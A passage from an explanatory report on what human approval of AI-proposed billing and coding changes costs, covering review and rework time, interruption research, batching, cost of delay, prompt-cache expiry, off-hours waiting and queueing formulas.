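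The company should base the idle cutoff on observation. Someone could sit beside several reviewers for, say, 50 reviews and note when they are reading, on the phone about the change, or away. The company can then choose the cutoff that brings the logged total closest to the observed one. It should also recalculate the review time with half and double that cutoff. If the result barely changes, the exact cutoff matters little, but a change from 3 minutes to 12 would mean the company doesn't yet have a reliable estimate.

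Whoever opens a repair ticket should enter the number of the change that caused the problem, so that the rework time can be attributed to that change. When one repair fixes several changes, the company can divide the minutes among them. It should report the total time for repairs with no identifiable cause separately. A comparison between the gated and autonomous versions should follow every change for the same length of time, perhaps 60 days, because older changes have had more time to fail.

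Bartolucci and Vivo write the human time for one AI-assisted item as

*T* = *r* + *MR*

where *r* is the review time, *M* is 1 if an error gets past the reviewer and comes back as work and 0 if not, and *R* is the time the repair takes. They argue that studies should report the full distribution of *T*, including rework, rather than only its mean. Rare long cases matter partly because other work has to wait behind them.

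Suppose each of the day's 60 billing changes takes 6 minutes to review, and one of them later needs two hours of repair. The median time per change is 6 minutes, and so is the 95th percentile, so neither reveals the repair. The mean is 8 minutes, although 59 changes took 6 minutes and one took 126. A chart of all 60 times would show the outlier. The company still needs the mean to calculate total labor, because 60 changes at 8 minutes come to eight hours a day, while using the median would give only six.

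## Interruptions and the cost of returning to other work

In the cancellation example, the support lead had to find her place again in the refund dispute after approving the request. Suppose she took one minute to turn to the request, find out who the customer was and what he wanted cancelled, and decide. She then needed three minutes to reread two emails and recheck a date in the dispute. The request took four minutes of her time, but the log records a one-minute approval, and the other three minutes look like time spent on the dispute.

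### Switch cost, resumption lag and attention residue

Switch cost is the speed and accuracy a person loses by changing to a different task instead of continuing with the same one. It arises even if she has finished the first task and never goes back to it.

Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, define resumption lag as the time a person takes to recollect her thoughts on returning to a task. Experimenters usually measure it from the moment they tell someone to resume until her first action, such as a mouse click. This measure covers only the first part of the time lost, since someone can click promptly and then work slowly or repeat a step.

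Attention residue is the part of a person's attention that stays on an earlier task while she works on the next one. If the support lead is still thinking about the refund dispute, she reviews the cancellation less well. Resumption lag instead affects the dispute, which she takes longer to resume.

Switching itself may take little time. The Field Recordings newsletter *Attention residue is making you less effective* reports a study in which workers lost a little over two seconds each time they toggled between applications or websites. At that rate, leaving other work for 60 approvals a day and coming back each time would take about four minutes in total. The figure is second-hand, and people often toggle between windows for a single task, so it is weak evidence of how long it takes to move between unrelated tasks.

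In *Why is it so hard to do my work?*, Leroy (2009) tested attention residue in two experiments and found that people had difficulty shifting their attention away from an unfinished task and did worse on the next one. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which participants did a word task and then appraised CVs. Those who had finished the word task under time pressure appraised the CVs better than those who hadn't finished it. They also did better than those who had finished without time pressure, perhaps because the deadline gave them a stronger sense of being done.

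Appraising CVs resembles approving an AI's proposals, since both involve judging material that someone else prepared. A request that interrupts unfinished work might therefore lower the catch rate even for a fresh reviewer, though Leroy didn't test approvals. Measuring time alone would not detect such a drop.

### How people find their place again

Altmann and Trafton (2002) use a model of memory for goals to explain why it is hard to resume a task. In the model, a suspended goal fades like any other memory while a person works on something else, and the goals of the interrupting task become stronger by comparison. To resume, she needs time before the interruption to fix the goal in her mind, or a visible cue afterwards that brings it back. They built a computer simulation of this process and fitted it to data from people solving the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the solver moves disks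 between pegs and has to remember a planned move while clearing other disks out of the way.

Later experiments support the model. In *Interruption of the tower of London task*, which used a similar puzzle, people took longer to recover a goal when they had been away from it longer or when the interruption was complex. Task switching alone didn't explain the whole delay. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) found the same two effects with interruptions of up to one minute. An approval that requires reading a contract should therefore delay the return to other work more than a routine click does, even if both approvals take the same time.

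The design of an approval request also affects how quickly the reviewer can resume other work. According to *Contextual cues aid recovery from interruption* (2006), people resumed faster if they had a moment to prepare before the interruption, but changes to what they saw on the screen slowed them down. An approval window that covers the reviewer's work and demands an immediate answer removes both the time to prepare and the visual cues. González and Mark (2005), in *Managing Currents of Work*, observed office workers asking visitors to wait until they had finished an email or a line of code. Software can likewise hold a request until the reviewer finishes a small piece of work.

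Notes also help people resume interrupted work. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they rely heavily on notes. The University of Washington describes a "ready-to-resume" plan from Leroy and Glomb, in which a person takes about a minute to write down where she left off and what remains. Before a long review, this could easily save more time than it takes. Before a one-minute approval, the note would take as long as the approval, so it is worth writing only if it saves more than a minute afterwards.

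### Returning to programming and office work

Resumption lags in laboratory experiments last seconds. Parnin and Rugaber expected programmers to need minutes, because they have to rebuild their understanding of a program. They measured edit lag, the time between returning to a programming task and making the first edit, in nearly 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers. Among sessions with any editing, programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10 percent and after more than 30 minutes in about 30 percent. Programmers who continued in the code they had last edited made their first edit sooner than those who first looked elsewhere.

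These delays are longer than the time a programmer would lose to a short approval. A new session began only after a break of at least 15 minutes, so the programmer may have been at lunch or in a meeting. She may also have spent the time before her first edit looking for a bug, which is productive work. Parnin and Rugaber cite another study, in which developers at industrial software companies typically needed 15 minutes to recover from an interruption.

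People also don't always return directly to their work after an interruption. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, recorded 2,267 hours of computer use by 27 people over two weeks. The participants' tasks ranged from programming to writing documents, and they received an average of 4.28 email alerts and 3.21 instant-message alerts an hour. When they responded to an alert immediately, they switched to the mail program in an average of 2.35 seconds and to the messaging program in 1.72 seconds.

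Iqbal and Horvitz divide what follows an alert into three phases: preparing to leave the current task, the diversion, and resuming the task. During the diversion, a person may open several other programs before she returns to her task. They counted a task as resumed only once she had spent more than 15 seconds in it, because people switch briefly between windows on the way back. A one-minute approval can therefore keep someone away from her work for much longer than a minute. Some of this time isn't wasted, because she may answer emails she would have had to answer later anyway.

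### Where the 23 minutes come from

According to UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, a summary of a *Forbes* article, it takes over 23 minutes "to fully regain focus" after an interruption. Schelenz, writing for the University of California's newsroom, says recovery can take almost half an hour. Both refer to the work of Gloria Mark, who studies attention at UC Irvine.

Mark's team followed 36 office workers for about three days each, timing every activity to the second. The workers returned to 81.9 percent of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, working on about two other tasks in between. Mark gave that exact average in an interview with Gallup, and it also appears in the slides for a talk in *The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008).

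The figure is therefore the time until workers went back to a task, and they were often doing useful work in the meantime. It doesn't measure how long they took to concentrate again after returning. The workers did report that reorienting themselves was hard, but Mark doesn't put a number on the difficulty.

*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), a published paper on 24 of these workers, reports a similar result. Interruptions cut short 57 percent of their stretches of work. The workers resumed 77.2 percent of the interrupted work the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the average, so a few very long absences probably pulled the average up. The study also left out interruptions about the task at hand, because workers found these helpful. It would have excluded a question about the refund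 dispute but counted an unrelated cancellation request.

Charging 23 minutes to every approval gives absurd results. In the billing case, 60 approvals would take about 29 hours a day.

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that interruptions did not slow people's main task. In the experiment, 48 people played a human-resources manager answering emails, and in some rounds a "supervisor" interrupted them every two minutes. A set of 12 emails took 22.8 minutes without interruptions and 20.3 to 20.6 minutes with them, excluding the interruptions themselves. Interrupted participants made no more errors, but they wrote slightly shorter emails and rated their stress above 9 on a 20-point scale, compared with about 7 without interruptions. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose. Short emails also offer many natural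 stopping points, and work such as a refund dispute may not.

Interruptions slow down other work. In *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time, But Don't Affect Stress*, Conard and Marsh gave 110 students a jigsaw puzzle. Those who weren't interrupted worked 26 percent faster than those interrupted once and 30 percent faster than those interrupted several times. The difference between one and several interruptions wasn't statistically significant, so the delay may not grow in proportion to their number.

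Based on these studies, returning to other work after an approval could take anywhere from no measurable extra time to 15 minutes. The studies examined interruptions from phone calls, colleagues, messages and laboratory tasks, whereas an AI system can hold its requests until the reviewer has time for them.

### Batching the billing approvals

Suppose the reviewer in the billing case loses 3 minutes each time she returns to other work. If she returns to it after each of the 60 changes, each change takes 9 minutes, including 6 for the review, and the total is 9 hours, more than an 8-hour day. If she reviews the changes in batches of ten, she returns to other work only six times, and the total falls to 6.3 hours.

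However, batching makes changes wait. Changes arrive at 7.5 an hour, so the average change in a batch of ten waits 36 minutes for the batch to fill. That adds up to 36 change-hours a day, which cost $720 at $20 per change-hour. The reviewer saves 2.7 hours, worth only $243 at her wage. At $1 per change-hour, the waiting would cost $36 and batching would be well worth it.

The best batch size balances these two costs. Let *λ* be the number of changes that arrive per hour, *w* the hourly wage, *s* the resumption time in hours, *h* the cost of a change-hour and *n* the number of changes in a batch. The reviewer starts *λ*/*n* batches an hour, and each one costs *ws* in resumption time. The first change in a batch waits for *n* − 1 others to arrive and the last doesn't wait at all, so the average wait is (*n* − 1)/(2*λ*) hours. Multiplying by *λ* changes an hour gives (*n* − 1)/2 change-hours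 of waiting per hour. Therefore:

hourly cost = *λws*/*n* + *h*(*n* − 1)/2

Larger batches reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where one more change in the batch would add as much waiting cost as it saves in resumption cost, which means *λws*/*n*² = *h*/2. Solving for *n* gives:

*n* = √(2*λws*/*h*)

Inventory managers use a formula of the same form to decide how much stock to order at once. With *λ* = 7.5, *w* = 90 and *s* = 0.05, the best batch size is 1.8, or about 2, when a change-hour costs $20, and about 8 when it costs $1.

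| Changes per batch | Reviewer's hours per day | Share of the 8-hour day | Daily cost at $20 per change-hour | Daily cost at $1 per change-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 113% | $270 | $270 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 94% | $215 | $139 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 88% | $250 | $98 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 80% | $594 | $62 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 79% | $747 | $63 |

The daily costs in the table cover only resumption time and the wait for a batch to fill. The formula assumes that the reviewer starts each batch as soon as it is complete. With batches of two, she is busy 94 percent of the day, so a new batch will often arrive while she is still working on an earlier one. The formula leaves out the time that changes then spend in a queue, and such queues grow steeply as a reviewer's spare time shrinks.

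Even a short queue can change which batch size is cheaper. Batches of three cost $35 a day more than batches of two. At $20 per change-hour, that equals 1.75 hours of waiting, or 1.75 minutes for each of the 60 changes. Batches of three are therefore cheaper if the half hour of reviewing time they save shortens the average wait in the queue by more than 1.75 minutes. It almost certainly does, because batches of two leave the reviewer so little spare time.

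A longer resumption time makes the problem worse. If returning to other work takes 15 minutes, the formula gives an optimal batch size of about four, but reviewing in batches of that size would take 9.75 hours a day, which is impossible. The company should first rule out any batch size that leaves the reviewer too little slack, then compare the costs of the rest.

The 9-hour figure for single approvals isn't a forecast of overtime either, because once the reviewer falls behind, the next change is already waiting when she finishes one. She starts it immediately, so she has no other work to resume. The backlog therefore creates unplanned batches. If she has no other duties, batching saves no resumption time and only adds delay. The billing reviewer has at most two hours of other work a day to protect from interruption, because the reviews alone fill 6 of her 8 hours.

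Batching also works only if the reviewer doesn't keep checking the list between batches. *Notifications and Awareness* (2009), a two-week field study of email alerts, found that some people interrupted themselves more often to check for mail when their alerts were off. A reviewer who keeps checking whether a batch is ready would lose some of the time batching was supposed to save. The company can test this by randomly choosing each morning whether requests reach her singly or in batches, and comparing how much other work she finishes on each kind of day.

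## Waiting time and what an hour of delay is worth

Batches of ten lost money when a change-hour cost $20 and saved money when it cost $1. To set a realistic price for its own change-hours, a company has to know what causes the waiting and what it delays.

### Where the time goes

Suppose someone asks for a tax-rate correction at 4:40 p.m., and the AI finishes its proposal at 4:52. The reviewer goes home at 5:00 without noticing it. She returns at 9:00 the next morning, opens her list at 9:10, deals with three earlier changes, and starts reviewing the correction at 9:28. She approves it at 9:34, almost 17 hours after the request.

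| Part of the delay | Time | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's running time | 12 minutes | a faster model |
| Time until the reviewer notices | 18 minutes | an alert |
| Closed hours | 16 hours | an evening shift |
| Queue behind other changes | 18 minutes | more reviewers, or fewer changes that need approval |
| The review itself | 6 minutes | a clearer display of the change |

The gate accounts for everything except the AI's 12 minutes, or 16 hours and 42 minutes.

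A log that records only when a proposal was ready and when the reviewer opened it doesn't show how much of the wait passed before she noticed the proposal and how much passed afterward, while it sat in her queue. The difference matters because an alert helps only if she hasn't noticed the proposal, but it interrupts her either way. Recording when she looks at her list of waiting proposals would separate the two.

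### What the delay holds up

A delay costs money only through its effects. The tax correction can wait overnight at no cost if the customer's next invoice doesn't go out until Friday. A delay becomes expensive when it keeps a customer from ordering, stops a colleague from working, or ties up money the company could have used. Information can also go out of date during the wait, and a deadline can pass.

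An hour of delay can do more harm at some times than at others. If an AI proposes freezing a stolen card, every minute of delay lets the thief spend more. A report that the AI finishes at 10 p.m. for a manager who reads it at 8 a.m. can wait ten hours without harm. A change that has to be in Friday's 5 p.m. software release can also wait without harm until 5 p.m., but missing that deadline causes all the harm at once.

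Because of these shapes, the average wait can be a poor guide. A reviewer who always takes exactly an hour has the same average as one who takes 10 minutes nine times out of ten and eight and a half hours the tenth time.

| Work waiting for approval | Assumed cost of delay | Steady reviewer | Erratic reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing a stolen card | $50 a minute, up to a $3,000 limit | $3,000 | $750 on average |
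| Overnight report, ready at 10 p.m. | nothing before 8 a.m. | $0 | $0 |
| Change for a 5 p.m. release, ready at 3 p.m. | $5,000 if it misses the release | $0 | $500 on average |

The erratic reviewer is much better for the stolen card and worse for the release. A flat rate of $20 an hour would put the cost of delay at $20 in all six cases. A flat rate works reasonably well for a large mix of changes whose costs rise steadily, but a company should price deadlines and emergencies separately.

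### How other fields put a price on time

The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2025) bases the value of travel time on a percentage of hourly income. The department's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a railway crossing where 1,000 cars a day wait two minutes each. With 1.52 people per car and $21.80 per person-hour, the delay costs $403,155 a year. California's transportation department, Caltrans (2026), notes that federal guidance doubles the hourly value for transit passengers while they are waiting.

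The crossing example multiplies the delay by the number of people in each car, and a company should likewise count everyone who is waiting for a change. If four colleagues can't continue until the reviewer approves it, an hour's delay means four lost hours of work.

Some minutes may be worth more than others. In its 1997 guidance, USDOT reported an argument that people can put a large block of saved time to other uses but can do little with a small one. But at an approval gate, each minute of delay can matter less when the wait is long. A colleague who waits 20 seconds loses all 20, whereas one who knows the wait will last three hours can start something else.

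Wages alone can badly understate the cost of delay. British officials used to value an hour of a lorry's time at the cost of employing its driver. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2025) replaced this with an estimate of what freight businesses would pay for a faster journey. The new value is £87 an hour for a heavy goods vehicle, and wages make up only about a quarter of it. In the billing case, the reviewer's wage is an even worse measure of the cost of waiting, because she doesn't do the waiting.

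The British method also charges for unreliability. For heavy goods vehicles, an hour of standard deviation in journey time costs 0.58 times as much as an hour of travel. The erratic reviewer's waits have a standard deviation of two and a half hours, so at $20 an hour the same method would charge $20 for the steady reviewer and $49 for the erratic one:

20 × (1 + 0.58 × 2.5) = 49

This ranks the two correctly for the Friday release but wrongly for the stolen card. The extra charge makes sense when people plan around an expected time and a late result disrupts the plan.

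The value of an hour of delay also varies between businesses. Binsuwadan, De Jong and Batley (2022), in *The value of travel time savings in freight transport*, collected 106 valuations from 56 studies to explain why they differ, and noted that values may vary by firm, period and country. A company can therefore borrow the method from transport, but it has to estimate the value of an hour from its own work.

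Trade economists express delay as an equivalent tariff on the goods. In *Time as a Trade Barrier*, Hummels and Schaur (2013) used US import data on how exporters choose between fast, expensive air cargo and slow, cheap ocean cargo. They estimated that each day in transit is equivalent to a tariff of 0.6 to 2.1 percent of the goods' value. *Revisiting Time as a Trade Barrier* (2019) examined border procedures, which resemble approvals more closely than shipping does. It found that an extra day of procedures was equivalent to a tariff of 0.82 percentage points, and that the time needed to prepare documents drove the effect.

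These estimates are far higher than the interest on the money tied up in a shipment. At 7 percent a year, the discount rate USDOT uses, interest on a $10,000 shipment is $1.92 a day, while even the lowest trade estimate is $60 a day. The difference presumably reflects costs such as missed delivery dates and idle production lines.

The same comparison can be applied to the billing case, where $20 per change-hour comes to $480 a day. Interest alone would justify that only if each change held up about $2.5 million in invoices. At the trade estimates, $23,000 to $80,000 would be enough, but those estimates reflect losses such as spoiled goods and stopped factories, which a late invoice doesn't cause. Late invoices therefore explain very little of the $20 unless the amounts are enormous.

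Product developers have a more direct method, which the consultant Donald Reinertsen popularized as the cost of delay. A team forecasts the profit from a product if it launches on time, forecasts it again for a launch one month later, and subtracts. A billing department could make a similar estimate for each kind of change. Suppose that on a typical day, six of the 60 changes each block a colleague whose time costs $90 an hour, and three each hold up a large order at $220 an hour. The other 51 cost a few cents an hour in interest. An hour's delay to all 60 would cost about $1,200, or $20 per change on average. Nearly all of that comes from nine changes, so approving them promptly would avoid most of the cost even if the others waited until the afternoon.

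Such forecasts can easily be wrong, but experiments can check them. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) describes tests in which Google slowed its results by 100 to 400 milliseconds for some users, who then made 0.2 to 0.6 percent fewer searches. These percentages can't be used to estimate the effect of waits of several hours, but a company could run a similar experiment. It could hold a random selection of low-risk changes for an extra hour after approval, then compare cancelled orders and complaints with those for the other changes.

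### When an approval outlasts the prompt cache

A late approval can also make an agent built on a language model more expensive to run. At each step, the agent's software sends the model the whole context, meaning the instructions, the conversation and the results of earlier steps. To avoid processing the same text repeatedly, the provider can store the model's intermediate calculations in a prompt cache and charge much less for the part already processed. If the approval arrives after the cache has expired, the model has to process the entire context again.

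According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the copy expires after five minutes by default, and each use renews it. The five minutes start when a request begins, so they include the time the model spends writing its proposal. If a reviewer opens a billing change immediately and takes the average 6 minutes, the copy will expire before they finish.

Anthropic's *Pricing* gives these prices for its model Claude Opus 5.5, per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one):

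| Operation | Price per million tokens | Price for a context of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading from the cache | $0.20 | $0.02 |
| Writing to the five-minute cache | $5 | $0.50 |
| Writing to the one-hour cache | $8 | $0.80 |

Suppose an agent has built up 100,000 tokens of context when it stops for approval. If the approval comes within five minutes, the next step reads the context for 2 cents. If it comes later, the software has to write the context to the cache again for 50 cents, so the delay costs 48 cents.

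The one-hour cache adds 30 cents at the start and saves 48 cents if the approval takes between five minutes and an hour, so it is worth buying if more than 62.5 percent of approvals fall in that range. It saves nothing on faster approvals, which don't need it, or on slower ones, because it expires before they arrive.

This cost is small in the billing case. If all 60 changes lost a cache of this size, the company would pay an extra $28.80 a day, compared with $540 for the reviewer's six hours. If ordinary software applies the approved change, the company pays nothing extra, because the model has no next step to take.

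Approving each action can cost much more. In the coding task with 22 permission prompts, the context might grow to 100,000 tokens and average 50,000 at each prompt. If every approval came after the cache expired, the extra charge would be 24 cents per prompt, or $5.28 for the task. Most of the developer's bill could then be for processing the same text again.

For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI keeps the cache for at least 30 minutes by default. Developers can raise that minimum to 12 hours for twice the price of writing to the cache. This is still shorter than the 16 hours between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m., although OpenAI may keep the cache longer than the minimum. The caches described in Google's *Context caching* last an hour by default, and their price depends partly on how long the developer stores the text.

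Keeping an agent waiting may otherwise cost nothing. Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour to run an agent on its servers but doesn't charge for the time the agent spends waiting for someone to confirm an action.

### Nights and weekends

In the billing case, all 60 changes arrive during the reviewer's eight working hours. If they arrived evenly around the clock instead, two thirds would come while she was away. Some would arrive just after she left and wait 16 hours, and others just before she returned, so their average wait would be eight hours. Averaged over all 60 changes, the wait would be

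(2/3) × 8 hours = 5 hours 20 minutes

before any queue forms. The real wait would be longer, because 40 changes would be on her list when she arrived.

More generally, let *c* be the length of a closed period and *H* the length of the whole cycle, both in hours. A share *c*/*H* of the changes arrives during the closed period and waits *c*/2 hours on average, so the period adds *c*²/(2*H*) hours to the average wait across all changes. Doubling the closed period within a cycle of the same length therefore quadruples the wait it adds.

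| When someone is reviewing | Average wait caused by closed hours |
|---|---|
| 8 hours in a row, every day | 5.3 hours |
| Two 4-hour shifts starting 12 hours apart, every day | 2.7 hours |
| 16 hours in a row, every day | 1.3 hours |
| 8 hours in a row, Monday to Friday | 15.2 hours |

Splitting the same eight hours into two shifts halves the wait, though few people would want to work such hours. With a single shift, closing at weekends almost triples the wait, mainly because of the 64 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning.

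At $20 per change-hour, waiting outside working hours would cost $6,400 a day even with a reviewer on duty every day, nearly 12 times the cost of her reviewing time. A second eight-hour shift at $90 an hour would cost $720 and cut waiting by 240 change-hours, so it would pay for itself if a change-hour at night cost more than $3.

But $20 may be far too high at night. If colleagues and customers are asleep too, a change that waits from midnight until 9 a.m. may hold up nothing. A company whose customers are all in one time zone might reasonably count only the hours of delay after it opens. For a company with customers around the world, the night shift could easily be worthwhile.

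### When other work can go on

Waiting for approval costs a company little when changes are independent, have no deadline, and everyone has other work to do. While one billing change waits, the AI can prepare the next, and the person who requested the first can answer email. The company finishes as many changes a day as before, but each goes live later.

However, other work doesn't help whoever is waiting for the result. A customer with a blocked order gains nothing when the AI corrects someone else's tax rate. The company can keep its staff and software fully occupied and still lose the order. Switching to other work also takes time, because the colleague has to find her place again when the approval arrives.

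Work that depends on the decision is harder to continue. The AI can assume the reviewer will approve and work ahead, which is often worthwhile because AI work is cheap. Suppose an agent has to wait at least 12 minutes for someone to approve its plan, and users reject 39 percent of plans, as they do in Claude Code. If the agent carries out the plan while it waits, at a cost of $1, the expected waste is 39 cents. The other 61 percent of the time, the result is ready 12 minutes sooner. At $20 an hour, this saves an average of $2.44 per plan.

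The agent can work ahead only if it can prepare the result without putting it into effect. For example, it can draft a refund before approval but can't send it. The possible loss is also much larger if people have to work ahead too. A person who spends an hour building on a plan that the reviewer then rejects loses $90 of work rather than $1.

A long wait can also make a proposed change out of date before it is reviewed. Suppose the AI prepares a discount rule on Monday, the customer signs a new contract on Tuesday, and the reviewer reaches the rule on Wednesday. Although the AI worked on other changes during those two days, it now has to prepare the rule again, or the reviewer may approve a discount that no longer applies.

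## The approval gate as a queue

Changes also wait while the reviewer is at her desk, because she can review only one at a time. In the billing case, reviews take up 6 hours of her 8-hour day. If changes arrive at random, the average change still waits about 18 minutes before she starts on it, three times as long as the review takes. With 20 percent more changes, the average wait would be 54 minutes.

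### Arrival rate, service rate and utilization

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes the gate with a few quantities. The arrival rate, *λ*, is the number of changes that become ready for review per hour, which is 7.5 in the billing case. The service rate is the number the reviewer could finish per hour if she never ran out of work. Her average review time, *τ*, is 6 minutes or 0.1 hours, so her service rate is 10. Utilization, *ρ*, is the share of her available time that incoming review work fills:

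*ρ* = *λτ* = 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.75

Utilization alone doesn't determine the wait. Suppose a change arrives exactly every 8 minutes and every review takes exactly 6. The reviewer finishes each change 2 minutes before the next one arrives, so nothing waits. Now suppose the AI delivers all 60 changes at 9 a.m. She is still busy for 6 hours, but the last change waits almost all of that time, and the average wait is nearly 3 hours.

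Random arrivals fall between these extremes. Some changes come in clusters, and the quiet periods don't make up for them, because she can't use a free half hour at 10 a.m. to review changes that arrive at 11.

### Little's law

The average number of changes waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. This is Little's law:

*L* = *λW*

John Little, who proved the law in 1961, explains in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011) that an item standing in a queue is also accumulating waiting time. Suppose the day's 60 changes wait a total of 18 hours. Dividing those 18 hours by 60 changes gives an average wait of 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes. Dividing them by the 8 hours of the day gives an average of 2.25 changes on the list. Because both averages come from the same total, multiplying the average wait by the arrival rate of 7.5 changes an hour gives the average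 number on the list (0.3 × 7.5 = 2.25).

The law holds exactly for a single day that starts and ends with an empty list, regardless of the order in which the reviewer takes the changes or whether more arrive after lunch. A company can use it to estimate the average wait without timing individual changes. If someone counts the list at random moments and finds four changes on average, with 7.5 arriving per hour, the average wait is 32 minutes. The law also applies to each kind of change separately, so the company can count only the urgent ones.

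Little's law can also be used to calculate the cost of waiting. If each waiting change costs $20 an hour, 2.25 waiting changes cost $45 an hour, or $360 over an eight-hour day. But the law relates past measurements, which Little distinguishes from forecasting. Predicting the wait at 72 changes a day requires assumptions about how changes arrive and how long reviews take.

### From review times to waiting times

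Suppose changes arrive at random, independently of one another, and the reviewer takes them in order. A new change waits for her to finish any review in progress and then to review everything ahead of it.

If every review takes exactly 6 minutes, a review in progress has 3 minutes left on average. A new change finds the reviewer busy 75 percent of the time, so this part of the wait averages 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 minutes. By Little's law, *λW* changes are ahead of it on average, and reviewing them takes *λWτ*, which equals *ρW*. In minutes, the average wait is therefore:

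*W* = 2.25 + 0.75*W*

Solving for *W* gives 9 minutes. The wait appears on both sides because each change waits behind others that are themselves waiting.

Real reviews vary in length, which makes the wait longer. Suppose nine reviews in ten take 2 minutes and the tenth takes 42. The average review still takes 6 minutes, and the reviewer is still busy for 6 hours a day. But she spends 70 percent of her reviewing time on the 42-minute cases, so a change that arrives during a review will probably arrive during a long one. In *CS 547 Lecture 16*, computer-science lecture notes, Myers derives the general result that customers are more likely to arrive during a long service period. When a change arrives during a review, the time left in that review averages 15 minutes instead of 3, and the average wait for all changes rises from 9 to 45 minutes.

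The squared coefficient of variation, *v*, measures this unevenness. It is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. If all reviews take equally long, *v* is 0. If the standard deviation equals the mean, *v* is 1. The time left in the current review averages (1 + *v*)/2 × *τ*, which leads to the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula, a result from the early 1930s:

*W* = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × *τ*

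The average wait is the product of three factors. The first is utilization divided by the unused share of the reviewer's time, the second is half the sum of one and the squared variation, and the third is the average review time. In the billing case, the first factor, *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), is 3 and the third, *τ*, is 6 minutes.

| Review times, all averaging 6 minutes | Squared variation | Average wait |
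|---|---|---|
| Every review takes 6 minutes | 0 | 9 minutes |
| Four in five take 3 minutes, the fifth takes 18 | 1 | 18 minutes |
| Nine in ten take 2 minutes, the tenth takes 42 | 4 | 45 minutes |

A company that knows only its average review time can't tell which row it is in. A small sample may not help either. If one review in ten is long on average, a log of five reviews will contain no long ones 59 percent of the time, and the company will conclude that all its reviews take 2 minutes.

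### Why waiting rises steeply before full load

When changes arrive in a cluster, the reviewer can clear the backlog only with her spare capacity. She can review 10 changes an hour. At 60 changes a day, 7.5 arrive each hour, so the backlog shrinks by 2.5 an hour. At 72 a day, 9 arrive each hour, and the backlog shrinks by only one. Clearing five extra changes then takes five hours instead of two, and changes that arrive in the meantime join the end of the queue.

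| Changes per day | Utilization | Average wait, squared variation of 1 | Time to clear a backlog of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| 60 | 75% | 18 minutes | 2 hours |
| 72 | 90% | 54 minutes | 5 hours |
| 76 | 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes | 10 hours |
| 78 | 97.5% | 3 hours 54 minutes | 20 hours |
| 80 | 100% | grows without limit | never |

The reviewer's two free hours keep waits short, though a manager who looks only at labor may regard them as waste. If he fills one of them with ten more changes a day, the average wait rises from 18 minutes to 42. Reviews then take one more hour of labor a day, but total waiting rises from 18 change-hours a day to 49, which costs another $620 a day at $20 per change-hour.

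These waits count only working time and hold only if unfinished changes stay in the queue until morning. At 60 changes a day, about three are unfinished at any moment, including the one under review, so about three would also wait overnight. If the reviewer stays late to clear the queue each day, the average wait is shorter than the formula gives. The difference is larger at 90 percent utilization, because a queue that starts empty takes several working days to reach its average length.

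### A second reviewer or a better order

A second reviewer working from the same list would cut the average wait from 18 minutes to about 1, because a change would wait only when both reviewers were busy, about 20 percent of the time. This would save 17 change-hours of waiting a day. The extra reviewer would cost $720 a day, so the hire would save money only if waiting costs more than about $42 per change-hour. If waiting costs $20 per change-hour, the company would spend $720 to save $340.

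A slightly heavier load reverses this. At 72 changes a day, a second reviewer saves 63 change-hours and pays for herself once a change-hour costs more than $11. At 60 changes a day with a squared variation of 4, the threshold is roughly $17.

All these thresholds assume that the second reviewer does nothing else. Together, the two would be busy for 6 of their 16 paid hours. A colleague who helps only when the list gets long would cost much less, because every minute she spends reviewing frees a minute for the first reviewer, and the company would mainly pay for the interruptions to her own work.

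Changing the order of review costs even less. In the example where nine urgent changes out of 60 account for nearly all the cost of delay, delaying all nine by an hour costs $1,200. If the reviewer takes changes in order of arrival, the nine wait 18 minutes each, which costs $360 a day. If she finishes her current review and then takes any urgent change next, they wait about 5 minutes each and the cost falls to about $100 a day. The other 51 wait about 20 minutes instead of 18. A full-time second reviewer could then save at most $100 a day.

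This works only if someone can recognize the urgent changes before opening them. Requesters could mark them, but every requester has a reason to mark their own as urgent. A reviewer who can recognize short reviews could also take those first. If nine reviews in ten take 2 minutes and the tenth takes 42, taking the short ones first cuts the average wait from 45 minutes to 19, although the long cases then wait almost an hour.

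### When errors return as work

Bartolucci and Vivo's May 2026 model applies the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula to work that people do with AI. Most tasks take only the review time, but a few take much longer because escaped errors return as rework. This variation can make tasks wait longer even when AI lowers the average human time per task.

In their example, a task takes one hour by hand, with a squared variation of 0.10. With AI, a person reviews each draft for half an hour. An error gets past her in 15 percent of tasks, and the repair takes 2 hours 20 minutes on average. Mean human time is then 0.85 hours, but the squared variation is 1.25. With one unit of human capacity, their formula gives these waits:

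| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait, work by hand | Average wait, AI-assisted work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 0.9 | 5.0 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 1.1 | grows without limit | 13.8 hours |

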